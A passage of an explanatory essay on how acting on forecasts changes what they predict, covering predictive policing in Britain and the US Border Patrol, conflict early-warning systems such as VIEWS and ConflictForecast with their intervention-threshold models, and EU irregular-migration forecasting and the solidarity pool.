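British police are becoming keener on AI, though not always on forecasts. Kent Police, the first UK force to try PredPol, cancelled its contract and said it had been "challenging" to show that the software reduced crime, according to Wilding and Burgess. But Andy Marsh, who runs the College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales, says the college is examining about 100 AI tools already in use, some of them for predictive policing, and wants to test them rigorously and spread the ones that work. *Policing and AI*, a page from the British research network SPRITE+ Hub, lists crime hot spots among the things police are trying to predict with AI.

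In June 2026 the UK also launched a national centre called PoliceAI. IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026) describes the centre's main aims as speeding up investigations and automating paperwork, which could free up 3,000 officers. Any time this saves may be easier to measure than any crime that a forecast prevents.

The human rights group Liberty objects to this expansion. Its *Demand Limits on Police AI* describes predictive policing algorithms as discriminatory and calls for independent tests before police use any AI system on the public, followed by continuous monitoring. Brantingham and colleagues instead ask whether police would be negligent if they ignored accurate forecasts for fear of bias. The two positions are closer than they seem, because the duty they raise depends on forecasts being accurate, and an independent test would check accuracy among other things.

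Los Angeles no longer has a contract with PredPol (renamed Geolitica), but US federal agents have been using predictions about individual drivers. Tau and Burke (2025), in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, found that the US Border Patrol records number plates through a network of cameras, many of them hidden, that reaches far beyond the border. An algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Agents may then ask local police to stop the driver, and the police find a traffic offence to justify the stop.

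Sheriff's deputies in Texas stopped Alek Schott in 2022 after an overnight business trip, held him at the roadside for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. "Nine times out of 10, this is what happens," a deputy said afterwards. In another case, police found no contraband in a delivery driver's truck but arrested him because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. Prosecutors brought no charges, and his employer estimates that clearing his name and recovering the trailer cost $20,000.

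Nobody has published a reliable success rate for these stops. One former agent told Tau and Burke that 85% of his stops turned up contraband once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official elsewhere knew of no successful seizure based on travel patterns alone. Border Patrol's parent agency says that strict policies and constitutional protections govern its use of plate readers but, citing national security, won't describe how it uses them.

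In *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits*, Cox (2026) reported in September that Border Patrol has Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams, which examine people's financial activity. Cox identified one team in Washington state and another in Texas. In May, after a tip from the Washington team, police in Montana stopped Kyle Olson, telling him that his number plate was partly obstructed. They charged him with driving under the influence, and later with possessing cannabis with intent to distribute. Olson says he was taking the cannabis home from the licensed farm where he works.

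The agent behind the tip wrote that he had seen "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity", according to Cox's report, quoted in Techdirt's *Predictive policing*. The stop turned up drugs, so the agency could count it as a success. But a fair assessment would also include all the stops that found nothing, and compare stops of flagged drivers with searches of drivers the system had not flagged. *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data*, from the US privacy group EPIC, calls on lawmakers to rein in such units.

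### Has anyone observed a runaway loop?

None of these studies recorded a runaway loop in a real police force. Detecting one would require following a model through many rounds of retraining, with records of its forecasts, where officers went, and whether a resident reported each crime or an officer discovered it. The Los Angeles study came closest to this, since its model updated every day and officers logged their time in the boxes. But the model forecast thefts and burglaries, which victims usually report themselves, so any loop there should have been weak. The share of crime in the algorithm's boxes also fell slightly when officers had its map, whereas in a runaway loop it would rise.

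There is better evidence for separate parts of a feedback loop than for the whole loop. Chicago's list was associated with more arrests for shootings, and later versions of the list counted arrests. In Pasco County, scores led to visits, which gave deputies more chances to make arrests that would count towards the next score. In Philadelphia, recorded violence was higher in all three groups that used forecasts, possibly because extra officers recorded assaults that nobody would have reported. But there were so few violent crimes that the difference could easily be due to chance.

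Border Patrol's programme may be more vulnerable to a feedback loop than any of the local ones. Drug smuggling has no victim to call the police, so most records of it come from stops and searches. In Ensign and colleagues' urn model, patrols eventually all go to the same area when all the records come from officers. If agents judge which routes are suspicious by where they have found drugs before, they could keep searching the same kinds of driver and never learn what others are carrying. Whether this happens depends on how the agency uses the results of its stops, which it has not disclosed.

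Police forces have rarely kept the records needed to detect a feedback loop, so the lack of field evidence for one is not very reassuring. When independent reviewers tried to test Bristol's child exploitation models in 2023, nobody could find the source code or the list of variables.

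## What happens to a conflict forecast when someone acts on it?

A forecast of war that leads to successful mediation will look like a false alarm. This probably doesn't happen often yet. Several systems forecast conflict fairly well, at least in places with recent fighting, but governments seem to act on few of their warnings.

### Four warning systems

The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Sweden's Uppsala University run the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS) and publish its forecasts for anyone to use. PRIO's *VIEWS* page describes monthly forecasts of deaths in conflicts that involve a state, up to three years ahead. The forecasts cover whole countries and, in some regions, squares about 55 kilometres wide. PRIO reports that the highest expected death tolls for 2026 are in Ukraine (about 28,300), Palestine/Israel, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria.

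The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh run ConflictForecast, which relies on news and uses two algorithms, as they explain in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2021). The first sorts the words of more than four million articles into topics such as terror, trade and religion. The second combines each country's mix of topics with the time since its last fighting to estimate the chance of an outbreak next month. Britain's Foreign Office funded a related model that also simulates the costs and benefits of intervening, according to the Janeway Institute's *Dynamic early warning of conflict*.

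ACLED, an organisation that records political violence worldwide, forecasts events instead of deaths. Its *CAST methodology* describes weekly forecasts of how many battles, explosions and attacks on civilians each province will have in each of the next six four-week periods.

The European Union's system starts with a statistical ranking of countries by their risk of violence over the next one to four years. *Improving the EU conflict early warning system for more effective prevention*, published by the EU's own security think tank, EUISS, describes the next steps. Officials add intelligence and expert judgement, and senior managers then cut a list of 20 countries to ten, considering the EU's interests and influence as well as the risk. The EU does not publish the ten. The developers tuned the statistical model to favour false alarms over underestimating risks.

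### Why new wars are the hard case

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random month that came just before an outbreak than to a random month that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Mueller and Rauh tested their model on every month from February 2005 to August 2020, each time using only earlier data, and it scored 0.92.

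A model that used only the time since each country's last fighting also got this high score of 0.92, because fighting tends to recur. In Mueller and Rauh's data, the monthly risk of a new outbreak is close to 40% just after fighting stops, and about 0.2% in countries that have had ten years of peace. (The published version of their article gives 30% and 0.5%, according to *The promise of machine learning in violent conflict forecasting* by Murphy, Sharpe and Huang (2024).) A foreign ministry can tell without software that a country which stopped fighting last month is dangerous.

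Mueller and Rauh call outbreaks after at least ten years of peace the "hard problem". For these, a model that used only conflict history scored 0.53, barely better than guessing. Adding news raised the score to 0.79, but such outbreaks are so rare that the model still gives many false alarms. *Why we fail to prevent civil wars* (Mueller and Rauh 2016) shows why. Civil war breaks out in about 2% of country-years. A model that catches 90% of these outbreaks and wrongly flags 20% of peaceful years gives about 12 warnings for each war it correctly predicts. If war broke out in only 0.2% of country-years, the same model would give about 112.

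VIEWS has similar trouble. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) tested a model that used only past patterns of violence. Its AUC over a 36-month forecast was 0.93, and only VIEWS' best combination of models beat it, by a small margin. PRIO also ran a contest for teams from 13 research institutions. PRIO reports that, as of February 2025, a benchmark model VIEWS had supplied was beating all of them.

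*Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (2022) says that forecasting systems tend to miss sudden escalations and halts in violence. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives an example from the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023. VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, but only seven squares had that many. Successful peacekeeping could in principle produce such a gap, but ordinary model error seems more likely here because the forecast looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. The paper was promoting a rival model, so the example may not be typical.

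### When is a warning worth acting on?

A ministry that receives 12 warnings for each war might still be right to act on all of them if acting is cheap and war is expensive. Mueller and Rauh turned this into a decision model. An intervention costs I, whether or not war was coming. A war costs V_D and peace costs V_P. If war was coming, the intervention prevents it with probability p. There are then four possible outcomes, and the last two columns give their costs under Mueller and Rauh's illustrative assumptions that a war costs $100 billion, peace costs nothing and an intervention costs $1 billion:

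| Situation | Cost | If p = 25% | If p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention, war was coming | pV_P + (1 − p)V_D + I | $76bn | $96bn |
| Intervention, no war was coming | V_P + I | $1bn | $1bn |
| No intervention, war | V_D | $100bn | $100bn |
| No intervention, peace | V_P | $0 | $0 |

If war is certain, intervening is worthwhile when I is less than p(V_D − V_P). If war has only a probability q, the expected saving shrinks in proportion, so the ministry should intervene when:

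q > I / [p(V_D − V_P)]

With p at 25%, the threshold is 1/25, or 4%. With p at 5%, it is 1/5, or 20%. Mueller and Rauh tried different cut-offs on the model's past forecasts and found almost the same thresholds, 4.7% and close to 20%. A ministry whose interventions are less effective should therefore wait until the forecast risk is higher before acting.

The model also shows what a forecast is worth. Outbreaks follow only about 3% of peaceful months, so intervening everywhere would save an average of $0.75 billion per intervention, which is less than an intervention costs. Of the cases the forecast flags at the 4.7% threshold, 16% lead to an outbreak, and the average saving per intervention rises to $4 billion. Under these assumptions, a ministry would run about 25 interventions a month, 84% of them in countries where no outbreak was coming.

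A cost of $100 billion per outbreak is hard to accept, though. Mueller and Rauh count any month with a battle death as an outbreak if the month before had none. Their data contain 2,112 outbreaks, which at $100 billion each would have cost $211 trillion, about two years of world output. If the average outbreak cost $10 billion instead, the threshold would be 40%, and the ministry would act almost exclusively in countries with recent fighting. *The Urgency of Conflict Prevention* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimates that a dollar of prevention could return as much as $103 in countries with recent violence, but that figure comes from a simulation, and the earlier model's assumptions imply only about $4.

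The model also covers only one decision, while real ministries can act again later. In *If You Have a Hammer*, Mueller describes a version in which a government chooses between preventing a conflict early and de-escalating it late. In this version, better forecasts encourage prevention, but good options for acting late can discourage it, because a government that expects to be able to calm a war down has less reason to stop it from starting.

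### What past prevention does to the data

The threshold applies to the risk without intervention, but models learn from records that include the effects of past mediation, aid and peacekeeping. Even a modest effect can change the decision. Suppose each country in a group would have a 5% risk of conflict if left alone, and quiet diplomacy has always prevented a quarter of the outbreaks. The recorded rate will be 3.75%, which is below the 4% threshold, so a ministry that followed the model would stop the diplomacy.

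Lesotho may be an example of prevention that looks like a forecasting error. Mueller and Rauh's model shows a long period of raised risk there around an apparent coup attempt in August 2014. No outbreak followed in the conflict data, so they use it as an example of a false positive. But southern African governments had sent Cyril Ramaphosa, then South Africa's deputy president, to mediate, and Lesotho held early elections. Without him, the crisis might have turned violent or ended much the same way. The forecast didn't prompt the mediation, because Mueller and Rauh only began publishing forecasts years later. If the mediation did prevent violence, this would be contamination by past prevention rather than performativity.

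Giving the model data on where interventions took place doesn't fully solve the problem, because peacekeepers tend to go to the worst cases. Suppose they go to countries with a 60% risk of renewed war and cut it to 40%, while countries without them have a 20% risk. A model trained on these cases would correctly forecast twice the risk in countries with peacekeepers. But if an official used it to estimate the risk if the peacekeepers left, the estimate would be 20%, when the actual risk would be 60%.

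Mueller and Rauh describe news about peace agreements, one of the stronger signals in their model, as highly indicative of conflict risk. This may be because only countries coming out of serious wars need peace agreements. The association doesn't show that signing one is dangerous.

It's hard to say how much past prevention distorts the forecasts, because there are few records of it. Mueller and Rauh note that nobody measures prevention efforts quantitatively outside countries with a history of conflict. Researchers and EU officials discussed the same gap at a workshop in March 2025. *The Future of Conflict Early Warning* (Schvitz, Corbane et al., 2025) reports a call for databases of past interventions, ideally with the date, place and a description of each. Participants thought that modern text-processing tools could extract much of this information even from rough written records.

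The UN has some of the necessary data. According to Murphy and colleagues, its mission in Darfur kept a database that included troop movements, ceasefire talks and diplomatic contacts, but mission leaders often resist sharing such data even with UN headquarters. Murphy and colleagues want forecasters to train models on mission records. If peacekeepers mostly record what happens near them, these models could have the same problem as policing models trained on incidents that police discover. Just under half of rebel attacks in Darfur took place more than 100 kilometres from the nearest peacekeeping camp.

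### How much peacekeepers and mediators achieve

Good estimates of how often interventions work are scarce, so Mueller and Rauh had to assume success rates of 25% or 5%. The evidence is better for peacekeeping after civil wars. In *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna found that peacekeepers tend to go where peace is hardest to keep. After accounting for this, she estimated that they cut the risk of renewed war by more than half. In a 2019 study, Håvard Hegre, who leads VIEWS, simulated different UN policies for 2001 to 2013 with Lisa Hultman and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård. They estimated that well-funded missions with strong mandates would have reduced major armed conflict by up to two-thirds compared with no peacekeeping.

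Mediation has a more mixed record. Kyle Beardsley argues in *The Mediation Dilemma* (2011) that it helps stop fighting in the short run, but the resulting peace is often less durable. If a forecast of conflict prompts mediation, it could therefore look wrong six months later, while the peace holds, but right after five years if fighting has resumed.

All of this research compares places that governments chose to help against places they didn't, so the estimates depend on how well researchers adjusted for that choice. The estimates also concern countries already at war or just out of it. It is much less clear whether early diplomacy works as well in countries that have been peaceful for decades, where a forecast would add most.

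If peacekeeping is this effective, a forecast that determined where peacekeepers went would greatly change the outcome it predicted. But the UN usually sends them to wars that are already well known. Biggs's test implies that a forecast has no influence if the UN would have sent the mission anyway.

### Warnings that nobody answered

EUISS found little sign that warnings lead to European spending on prevention. The EU did not increase crisis prevention spending in Georgia until after war broke out in 2008, despite specific outside warnings. It made no serious preventive effort in Mali before the crisis of 2012, or in Burkina Faso before 2015. The EU's warning system gives recommendations to EU delegations, which must report on what they do but usually get no extra budget and are not required to act. EUISS says the system falls short most in the effectiveness of the preventive measures.

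These cases probably make the record look worse than it is. People look for ignored warnings after a war has started, but when a warning leads to successful mediation, there is no war to investigate. Because the EU keeps its ten priority countries secret, outsiders can't check whether spending rose in those that stayed calm. Some workshop participants asked for documented cases in which a warning led to action.

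British, German and Canadian officials use VIEWS forecasts but rarely tell the developers how, according to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to one of its funders. PRIO says it has no way of knowing what role the forecasts play in decisions. In a survey for the 2025 workshop, most of the policymakers who responded used quantitative data regularly, but few had adopted AI tools. Respondents blamed poor access, lack of training and doubts about the data.

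*Warning Without Response*, by Monnier, Benett and colleagues, suggests that attention follows violence because officials want more certainty before they act, current crises take up their time and money, and sometimes nobody is in place to respond. Mueller and Rauh suggested in 2016 that false alarms also matter. They estimated that a government acting at one warning level would make five interventions for each war it prevented, but would need only three if it waited until a war had started. They didn't think this justified waiting, because stopping a war is much harder than preventing one.

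If few people act on forecasts, ordinary accuracy scores are nearly valid. Consider 100 warnings from Mueller and Rauh's model, 16 of which would be followed by an outbreak if nobody acted. If governments act on ten, chosen at random, and their interventions work a quarter of the time, the expected number of outbreaks falls from 16 to 15.6. Chance alone would typically move the number by about four. Even if governments acted on all 100, the expected number would fall only to 12. Successful prevention therefore can't explain much of the error in a model that does badly today, unless governments are acting on its forecasts far more often, or more effectively, than they disclose. But a good score still doesn't show what the risk would be without intervention.

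Some forecasts appear to be more closely linked to action. Murphy and colleagues report that peacekeepers in Mali combined predictive analysis with mortar-detection equipment to head off attacks in the northern region of Kidal. Those forecasts protected the peacekeepers, which is a more modest aim than preventing a war.

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO, 2025) presented a blueprint for a fund that would pay out before a food crisis escalates, and PRIO is helping to design a conflict index for it. PRIO says the aim is to build VIEWS forecasts into the decision process automatically where feasible, though the fund had not launched as of February 2026. An automatic trigger would make the response jump when a forecast crossed a threshold, as with the peacekeepers in the earlier example. But the money would go towards preventing hunger rather than fighting. If it worked, the forecast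 of fighting could still come true, while an FAO warning of hunger based on that forecast would turn out wrong and look exaggerated.

### Could a published warning feed a conflict?

A public forecast might also make war more likely. Investors might pull out of a country that VIEWS rated as dangerous, which would reduce employment and weaken its government. Aid agencies might withdraw staff, and armed groups might start buying weapons in case their rivals did so first. Mueller and Rauh acknowledge that their model assumes risks do not respond to the forecast. They leave for future research the possibility that publication changes the beliefs of local or foreign actors, and so the risk itself, and they don't offer a measured case of this. A warning could also make war less likely if it frightened leaders into compromise.

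Their model gives an idea of how large the effect would have to be to matter. Suppose publishing a warning adds one percentage point to the risk of war, and interventions work a quarter of the time. The extra danger then costs $0.75 billion on average, and the threshold for a public warning rises from 4% to 7%. For a typical flagged country, with a risk of 16%, publication would have to add four points before warning and intervening did more harm than staying silent. Publishing a frightening forecast is worst when governments ignore it, because any added risk then has no offsetting benefit.

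The danger also depends on how much the forecast adds to what investors already know. A forecast of many deaths in Ukraine or Sudan adds little. A sudden warning about a country that has been peaceful for decades could add much more, but such warnings are the least reliable. Murphy and colleagues cite Thomas Chadefaux's research on government bonds, which found that investors commonly underestimate the risk of war and seem surprised when it comes. This suggests that a trusted warning could move markets, but it doesn't show that any existing forecast has done so.

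Researchers could test the investor part of this fear without much expense. VIEWS publishes forecasts every month, so they could look for months in which a country's forecast rose sharply without any obvious news, and check whether the country's borrowing costs rose in the following days. Effects on armed groups would be far harder to detect, because commanders don't disclose whether they have read a forecast.

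Secrecy avoids the risk of alarming people, and participants in the 2025 workshop thought that forecasters should keep some results confidential. But secrecy in the EU's system also means that outsiders can't tell whether the EU chose the right ten countries or did anything for them, and voters who might have demanded action never hear the warning.

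## How do migration forecasts change borders, reception and the counts themselves?

EU law requires the European Commission to forecast irregular migration every year, when it decides which member states need help. This formally ties forecasts to action much more closely than in foreign policy, where few governments seem to act on warnings of war, but so far the forecast has had little visible effect on how much help countries get. Border operations matter more, because they can change both the number of people who cross and the share of them that officials count.

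### Who forecasts what

The EU Agency for Asylum forecasts asylum applications. Frontex, the EU's border agency, counts irregular crossings and assesses risks at the external border. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, developed the method used to forecast crossings each year.

Asylum applications and irregular border crossings don't always move together. In *The European Annual Asylum and Migration Report (2025)*, the European Commission counted 871,000 applications in the year to June 2025. Venezuelans lodged a record number, mostly in Spain. They can travel to the EU without a visa, so a forecast of irregular crossings would have missed them even if it had been perfectly accurate.

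ITFLOWS, an EU-funded research project, built the EUMigraTool to help charities and local authorities prepare for migrant arrivals.

### Five routes, one year ahead

An earlier JRC model predicted crossings six months ahead from data alone, but it wasn't consistently accurate because few data series give timely warning of sudden changes. Bosco, Minora and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Migration Policies with Forecasts*, therefore added human judgement. Their model gives a range for total crossings over the next 12 months on each of five routes: the Western, Central and Eastern Mediterranean, the Western Balkans, and the Atlantic route from West Africa to the Canary Islands.

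The model is a neural network with only three inputs: the year, the month and a number called the class, which describes how busy the route is. To train it, the researchers computed the class by comparing each month's past crossings with the standard deviation (a measure of spread) for that calendar month. If the standard deviation for June on some route is 1,000 crossings, a June with fewer than 1,000 crossings is in class 0 ("stable"), one with 1,000 to 1,999 is in class 0.5 ("moderately unstable"), and one with 2,000 or more is in class 1 ("unstable").

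Analysts have to supply the class for future months. They consider wars, economic conditions, smuggling and efforts to stop it, and the modellers turn their views into a number. The number can fall between classes, such as 0.2, or go above 1 if they expect a record.

The researchers then run 100 trained networks and discard the highest and lowest tenth of the results for each month. They build 10,000 artificial years by drawing each month's figure at random from the remaining results. The lowest and highest yearly totals become the forecast range.

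This range shows how much the networks' forecasts differ, not how uncertain the future is. All the networks use the same class, so if the analysts get it wrong, all the forecasts are likely to be wrong. Drawing each month separately also lets high and low months cancel out, although a war that raises arrivals in June will probably raise them in July too.

Bosco and colleagues tested the model on 32 overlapping 12-month periods between February 2021 and August 2024. They measured error as the distance from the real total to the nearest edge of the range, with zero error for a total inside it. The last column below spreads the total error over only the periods when the model missed:

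| Route | Periods within the range | Average error, all periods | Average error when it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Mediterranean | 30 of 32 | 89 | 1,400 |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 28 of 32 | 189 | 1,500 |
| Central Mediterranean | 22 of 32 | 2,213 | 7,100 |
| West Africa | 20 of 32 | 1,570 | 4,200 |
| Western Balkans | 19 of 32 | 4,936 | 12,200 |

For the Western Balkans, an average miss was about as large as the number of crossings Croatia recorded in the year to June 2025. Bosco and colleagues' claim that the error was "never significantly large", even outside the range, is hard to accept there. The 32 periods are also less evidence than they seem, because each shares 11 of its 12 months with the next. The 43 months of test data contain only three 12-month periods that don't overlap.

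A bigger problem is that no analysts took part. The researchers computed the class from the crossings that actually happened, then averaged it over each half-year to imitate an expert's vaguer view. In the June example, entering "class 1" amounts to entering the fact that at least 2,000 people will come. The tests show that the model can turn a roughly correct judgement into a number, but they don't show that experts can make such a judgement a year ahead.

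When the researchers removed a little detail by rounding each half-year's class to 0, 0.5 or 1, the Western Balkans forecast was right in only 10 periods and its average error more than doubled. Only the Eastern Mediterranean forecast improved on both measures, with 31 periods right instead of 28 and a lower average error. On the West African route, crossings had risen far above anything in the training data, and allowing a class of up to 1.2 raised the score from 20 to 26. But the researchers already knew about the surge when they made that change.

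Real forecasts also have to extend further ahead than the tests did. Frontex publishes its figures two or three months late, so a forecast for the next 12 months may have to reach 15 months beyond the latest data.

### From forecast to help

Under the Asylum and Migration Management Regulation, part of the EU's 2024 Pact on Migration and Asylum, the Commission reports each year on the 12 months to June and gives a projection for the coming year. It also decides which member states are under pressure and proposes a "solidarity pool" of help for them. Ministers in the Council of the EU then decide the pool's size and each country's contribution.

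The Commission explains how it classifies states in *Methodology for the purposes of Commission implementing decision pursuant to Article 11* (2025). It starts with each country's fair share, based on population and GDP. It then calculates a weighted total of irregular crossings, sea rescues, asylum applications, people who have moved on from other member states and several other counts. A country with a fair share of 2% but 6% of the weighted total would have three times its fair share. Officials then add figures such as return orders and refusals of entry, and can adjust the result by a few percentage points for circumstances not reflected in the figures.

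A country can also qualify on sea rescues alone. In the first cycle, Greece and Cyprus were under pressure on the overall measure. Italy and Spain qualified through rescues, since each took in about 40% of the nearly 97,000 people rescuers brought ashore.

All of these counts describe the past, and they do not include the JRC's projection. Judgements about the future do affect a lower category, "at risk of migratory pressure". A country can fall into this category because, for example, Russia or Belarus might send migrants across its border to put pressure on the EU.

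The categories bring different benefits. States under pressure can draw on the pool and don't have to deliver their own contributions. Other states can contribute by taking in asylum seekers from them, paying money, or sending staff and equipment. States at risk get priority for other EU support, such as operational help from its agencies. States facing a "significant migratory situation", meaning that five years of arrivals have brought their systems to the limit of their capacity, can ask to contribute less.

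### How much weight the forecast carries

The forecast could matter most in setting the size of the pool. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision* (2025) for the 2026 pool relied partly on the projection, but the Commission proposed 30,000 relocations or €600 million, the minimum the regulation allows. A lower forecast could not have reduced those figures, and no public information shows how high a forecast would have needed to be to raise them.

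Ministers then cut the pool because the new system would apply only from mid-June 2026. A Council of the EU note on the proposal (2025) starts from 16,685 relocations, which matches the legal minimum of 30,000 scaled to the 203 days left in the year. It raises this to about 21,000 to allow for the seasonal pattern of arrivals in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The Council of the EU (2025) adopted 21,000, or €420 million.

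The size of the 2026 solidarity pool was also the result of a political fight. Spain objected in a statement to the Council of the EU that the Commission's figures were already the minimum and that the smaller pool departed from the regulation. Hungary and Slovakia voted against the decision, while Spain, Cyprus, Latvia and Portugal abstained, according to Agence Europe's *Written procedure adopting solidarity pool for 2026 closed despite Spain’s concerns*. Countries also differed over what kind of help to give. The Netherlands had said it would take no asylum seekers under the scheme and pledged €21.9 million instead, according to Agence Europe's *Annual solidarity pool under ‘Pact’*.

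The second cycle was similar. Irregular crossings fell by more than a third in the first half of 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lists nations under migratory pressure as illegal crossings decline sharply* (2026), but the Commission again named Greece, Cyprus, Italy and Spain as under pressure. On 3 December 2026 ministers agreed the pool for 2027. The Brussels Times' *EU to finalise migration solidarity pool as six nations seek exemptions* (2026) gives the starting figure as 30,000 relocations or €600 million, the same minimum as a year earlier. Austria, Croatia, Czechia, Estonia and Poland received full exemptions, and Bulgaria will contribute ten relocations.

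The outcome was 11,000 relocations, with less support for the four Mediterranean countries than the Commission had proposed, according to Euronews' *EU reduces migration solidarity to 11,000 relocations* (2026). The exemptions probably explain part of the gap between 30,000 and 11,000, and contributions in money or staff may explain more.

In the terms of the 1954 theorem, the pool's response to the forecast has been almost flat. A different projection might have led to the same help, in which case the forecast had no influence by Biggs's test. The forecast may matter more inside ministries, where officials plan for emergencies. Outsiders can't check this because the Commission publishes only a summary of the projection and classifies the details.

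### What a crossing count measures

Past crossings partly determine who gets help, and they also train the JRC's model. But Frontex's figures cover only the crossings that officials detect. At a land border, detection often depends on a patrol happening to see the crossing, as it might a drug deal. The same person can also appear in the figures several times.

Suppose 1,000 people cross a stretch of land border each month, and guards detect half of them. Frontex then sends more patrols because of a forecast, and guards detect 80% of those who still cross there. What happens to the count depends on how many people the patrols put off, and where those people go:

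| Effect of the patrols | People who cross | Crossings recorded |
|---|---|---|
| No extra patrols | 1,000 | 500 |
| 20% give up | 800 | 640 |
| 50% give up | 500 | 400 |
| 25% give up and 25% cross at an unreinforced stretch nearby | 750 | 525 |

A forecast of rising crossings would look correct in the second and fourth rows, although fewer people crossed in both, and like a false alarm in the third. An analyst who had only the count couldn't tell these cases apart. Whether a model trained on that count learned that this border was getting busier or quieter would depend on how the patrols had worked.

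EU counts of English Channel crossings can mislead because they include people caught trying to leave France. The Commission reports that recorded crossings from France to the UK rose by 15% in the year to June 2025, to over 72,000. The number of people who reached the UK rose by about 35%. French authorities stopped 40% of the recorded attempts, and the growth rates imply that they had stopped about half in the previous year.

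Repeated attempts add to the confusion. If 1,000 people keep trying until they get across, and police stop 40% of attempts, the group will make about 1,667 attempts. The police could record every attempt, and 1,000 people would still arrive.

Sea arrivals are probably easier to count than land crossings, because people rescuers bring ashore rarely go unnoticed. A count from the Canary Islands may be close to the number of people who land there, while a count from a forested land border may depend heavily on patrols. The JRC's model uses both kinds of count in the same way.

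Counting also has new financial consequences. A government that registers everyone who arrives looks more burdened than one that lets people travel on unrecorded, and so has a better claim on the pool. The Commission partly guards against this by also counting people who later turn up in other member states. It can also release contributors from their pledges if a country seriously neglects its duties towards asylum seekers.

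### Moving people to another route

The Commission's 2025 report gives two fairly clear cases of route displacement. Stronger surveillance in Mauritania and Senegal led smugglers to move departures for the Canary Islands to Guinea-Bissau, Guinea and The Gambia. In the Western Balkans, smugglers avoided police operations in Serbia from late October 2023 by moving to the route from Bosnia and Herzegovina into Croatia. Croatia then recorded 76% of the region's arrivals in the year to June 2025.

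Total crossings still fell on both routes, so displacement probably didn't cancel out the effect of the operations. But the Commission, which helps pay for these operations, doesn't estimate how many people changed route rather than giving up. To measure displacement properly, researchers would need the dates of each operation, counts from neighbouring stretches of border and, ideally, a measure of how hard guards were looking in each place.

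Other shifts are harder to interpret. Departures from Morocco fell sharply after it strengthened surveillance with Spain, while crossings from Algeria to Spain's Balearic Islands rose. Some people may have switched routes, but the Algerian route could also have grown for unrelated reasons. Departures from Tunisia for Italy fell while those from Libya rose, and the Commission attributes the Libyan rise to smugglers exploiting instability there.

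How displacement affects a forecast's score depends on where the modellers draw their boundaries. The JRC's model treats the Western Balkans as one route, so a move from Serbia's border to Croatia's needn't cause an error, but a forecast for Croatia alone would have been far too low. If smugglers moved 3,000 people from one of the five routes to another, the forecast for the first route would be 3,000 too high and the forecast for the second 3,000 too low, even if the total for Europe was right.

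The model's training data also reflects past operations. Bosco and colleagues note that the fall in Western Balkan crossings in 2023 might be due to tighter border controls. Frontex had been running operations in the region since 2021. But the model has no separate input for border controls, so analysts have to work out whether crossings would stay low if the guards left.

The Commission's public forecast for 2026 has the same limitation. The Commission expected crossings to be lower than in 2024 on all the main routes, partly because of cooperation with North African countries, stronger borders and action against smugglers, so the forecast is of arrivals with those policies in place. A minister who took it as evidence that the policies were no longer needed would make the same mistake as a ministry that withdraws its mediators because a district is calm.

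The large drop in crossings in the first half of 2026 fits that forecast, but it is weak evidence for the method. Crossings were already falling when the Commission made the forecast, so assuming that the trend would continue would have produced the same forecast. The drop also does not show how much the policies achieved. The Commission attributes part of the earlier drop in arrivals in Cyprus to the collapse of the Assad regime in Syria.

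### Beds or barriers

The same forecast can be used to help people who arrive or to stop people from arriving. Money from the solidarity pool can pay for asylum and reception systems, but also for border management and, under some conditions, for projects outside the EU that aim to reduce arrivals. The law doesn't require a high forecast to lead to one rather than the other.

Using a forecast to prepare reception probably has little effect on how many people come, at least within a few months, so forecasters can check the forecast against actual arrivals. Using it to block arrivals is meant to bring the number below the forecast, so a low count doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. The two uses can interfere with each other. Suppose a country expects 10,000 arrivals and rents 10,000 beds, but a border operation cuts arrivals to 6,000. The finance ministry sees 4,000 empty beds, concludes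 that the forecasters exaggerated, and pays for only 6,000 beds the next year. If the operation then ends and 10,000 people come, 4,000 of them will have nowhere to sleep.

The Commission reports that Finland, Denmark and Sweden reduced their reception capacity because they had few applicants, while Greece, Belgium and several other countries struggled to provide enough. Cutting places can be a sensible saving, as long as the low numbers don't depend on an operation or an agreement that might soon end.

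Blocking can also do harm that arrival figures don't show. Boats from Guinea-Bissau and Guinea travel further to reach the Canary Islands than boats from Mauritania. The Atlantic was already one of the two deadliest sea routes to the EU, and at least 3,000 people died or went missing at sea on their way to Europe in the year to June 2025. An operation that halved departures but doubled the risk of death on each journey would leave the number of deaths unchanged, yet the fall in arrivals would make it look successful.

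Human rights groups have raised this kind of worry about the EUMigraTool. A border force could decide where to stop people using the same forecast that a charity uses to decide where they will need shelter. The risk depends partly on how detailed the forecast is. The JRC's model gives one yearly range for a whole route, which is too coarse for directing a patrol boat or planning how many beds a town needs. It could more easily help a government decide which transit country to approach for a deal on stopping departures. Restricting access to a tool would make it harder to misuse, but also harder for outsiders to see how officials use it.

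### High hopes

In 2023 Steffen Angenendt, Anne Koch and Jasper Tjaden of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs argued in *Predicting Irregular Migration: High Hopes, Meagre Results* that forecasts had delivered much less than governments hoped for.

Bosco and colleagues don't respond to that critique directly, but they concede much of the case against forecasting. They cite Jakub Bijak and Arkadiusz Wiśniowski, who concluded that migration is barely predictable and that forecasts too far ahead are useless. They also accept that their model can't predict events that past data gave no sign of, and that analysts may miss political shocks too. In 2023, for example, political change in Tunisia helped push crossings on the Central Mediterranean route to new highs.

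In defence, they argue that analysts can supply some of what the data lack, and that giving a range is more honest than giving a single number. They add that officials find a forecast easier to understand and trust when policy analysts have contributed to it. This seems reasonable, but it also calls for caution, since officials may trust a forecast more because it contains their colleagues' expectations, including the expectation that current policies will work.

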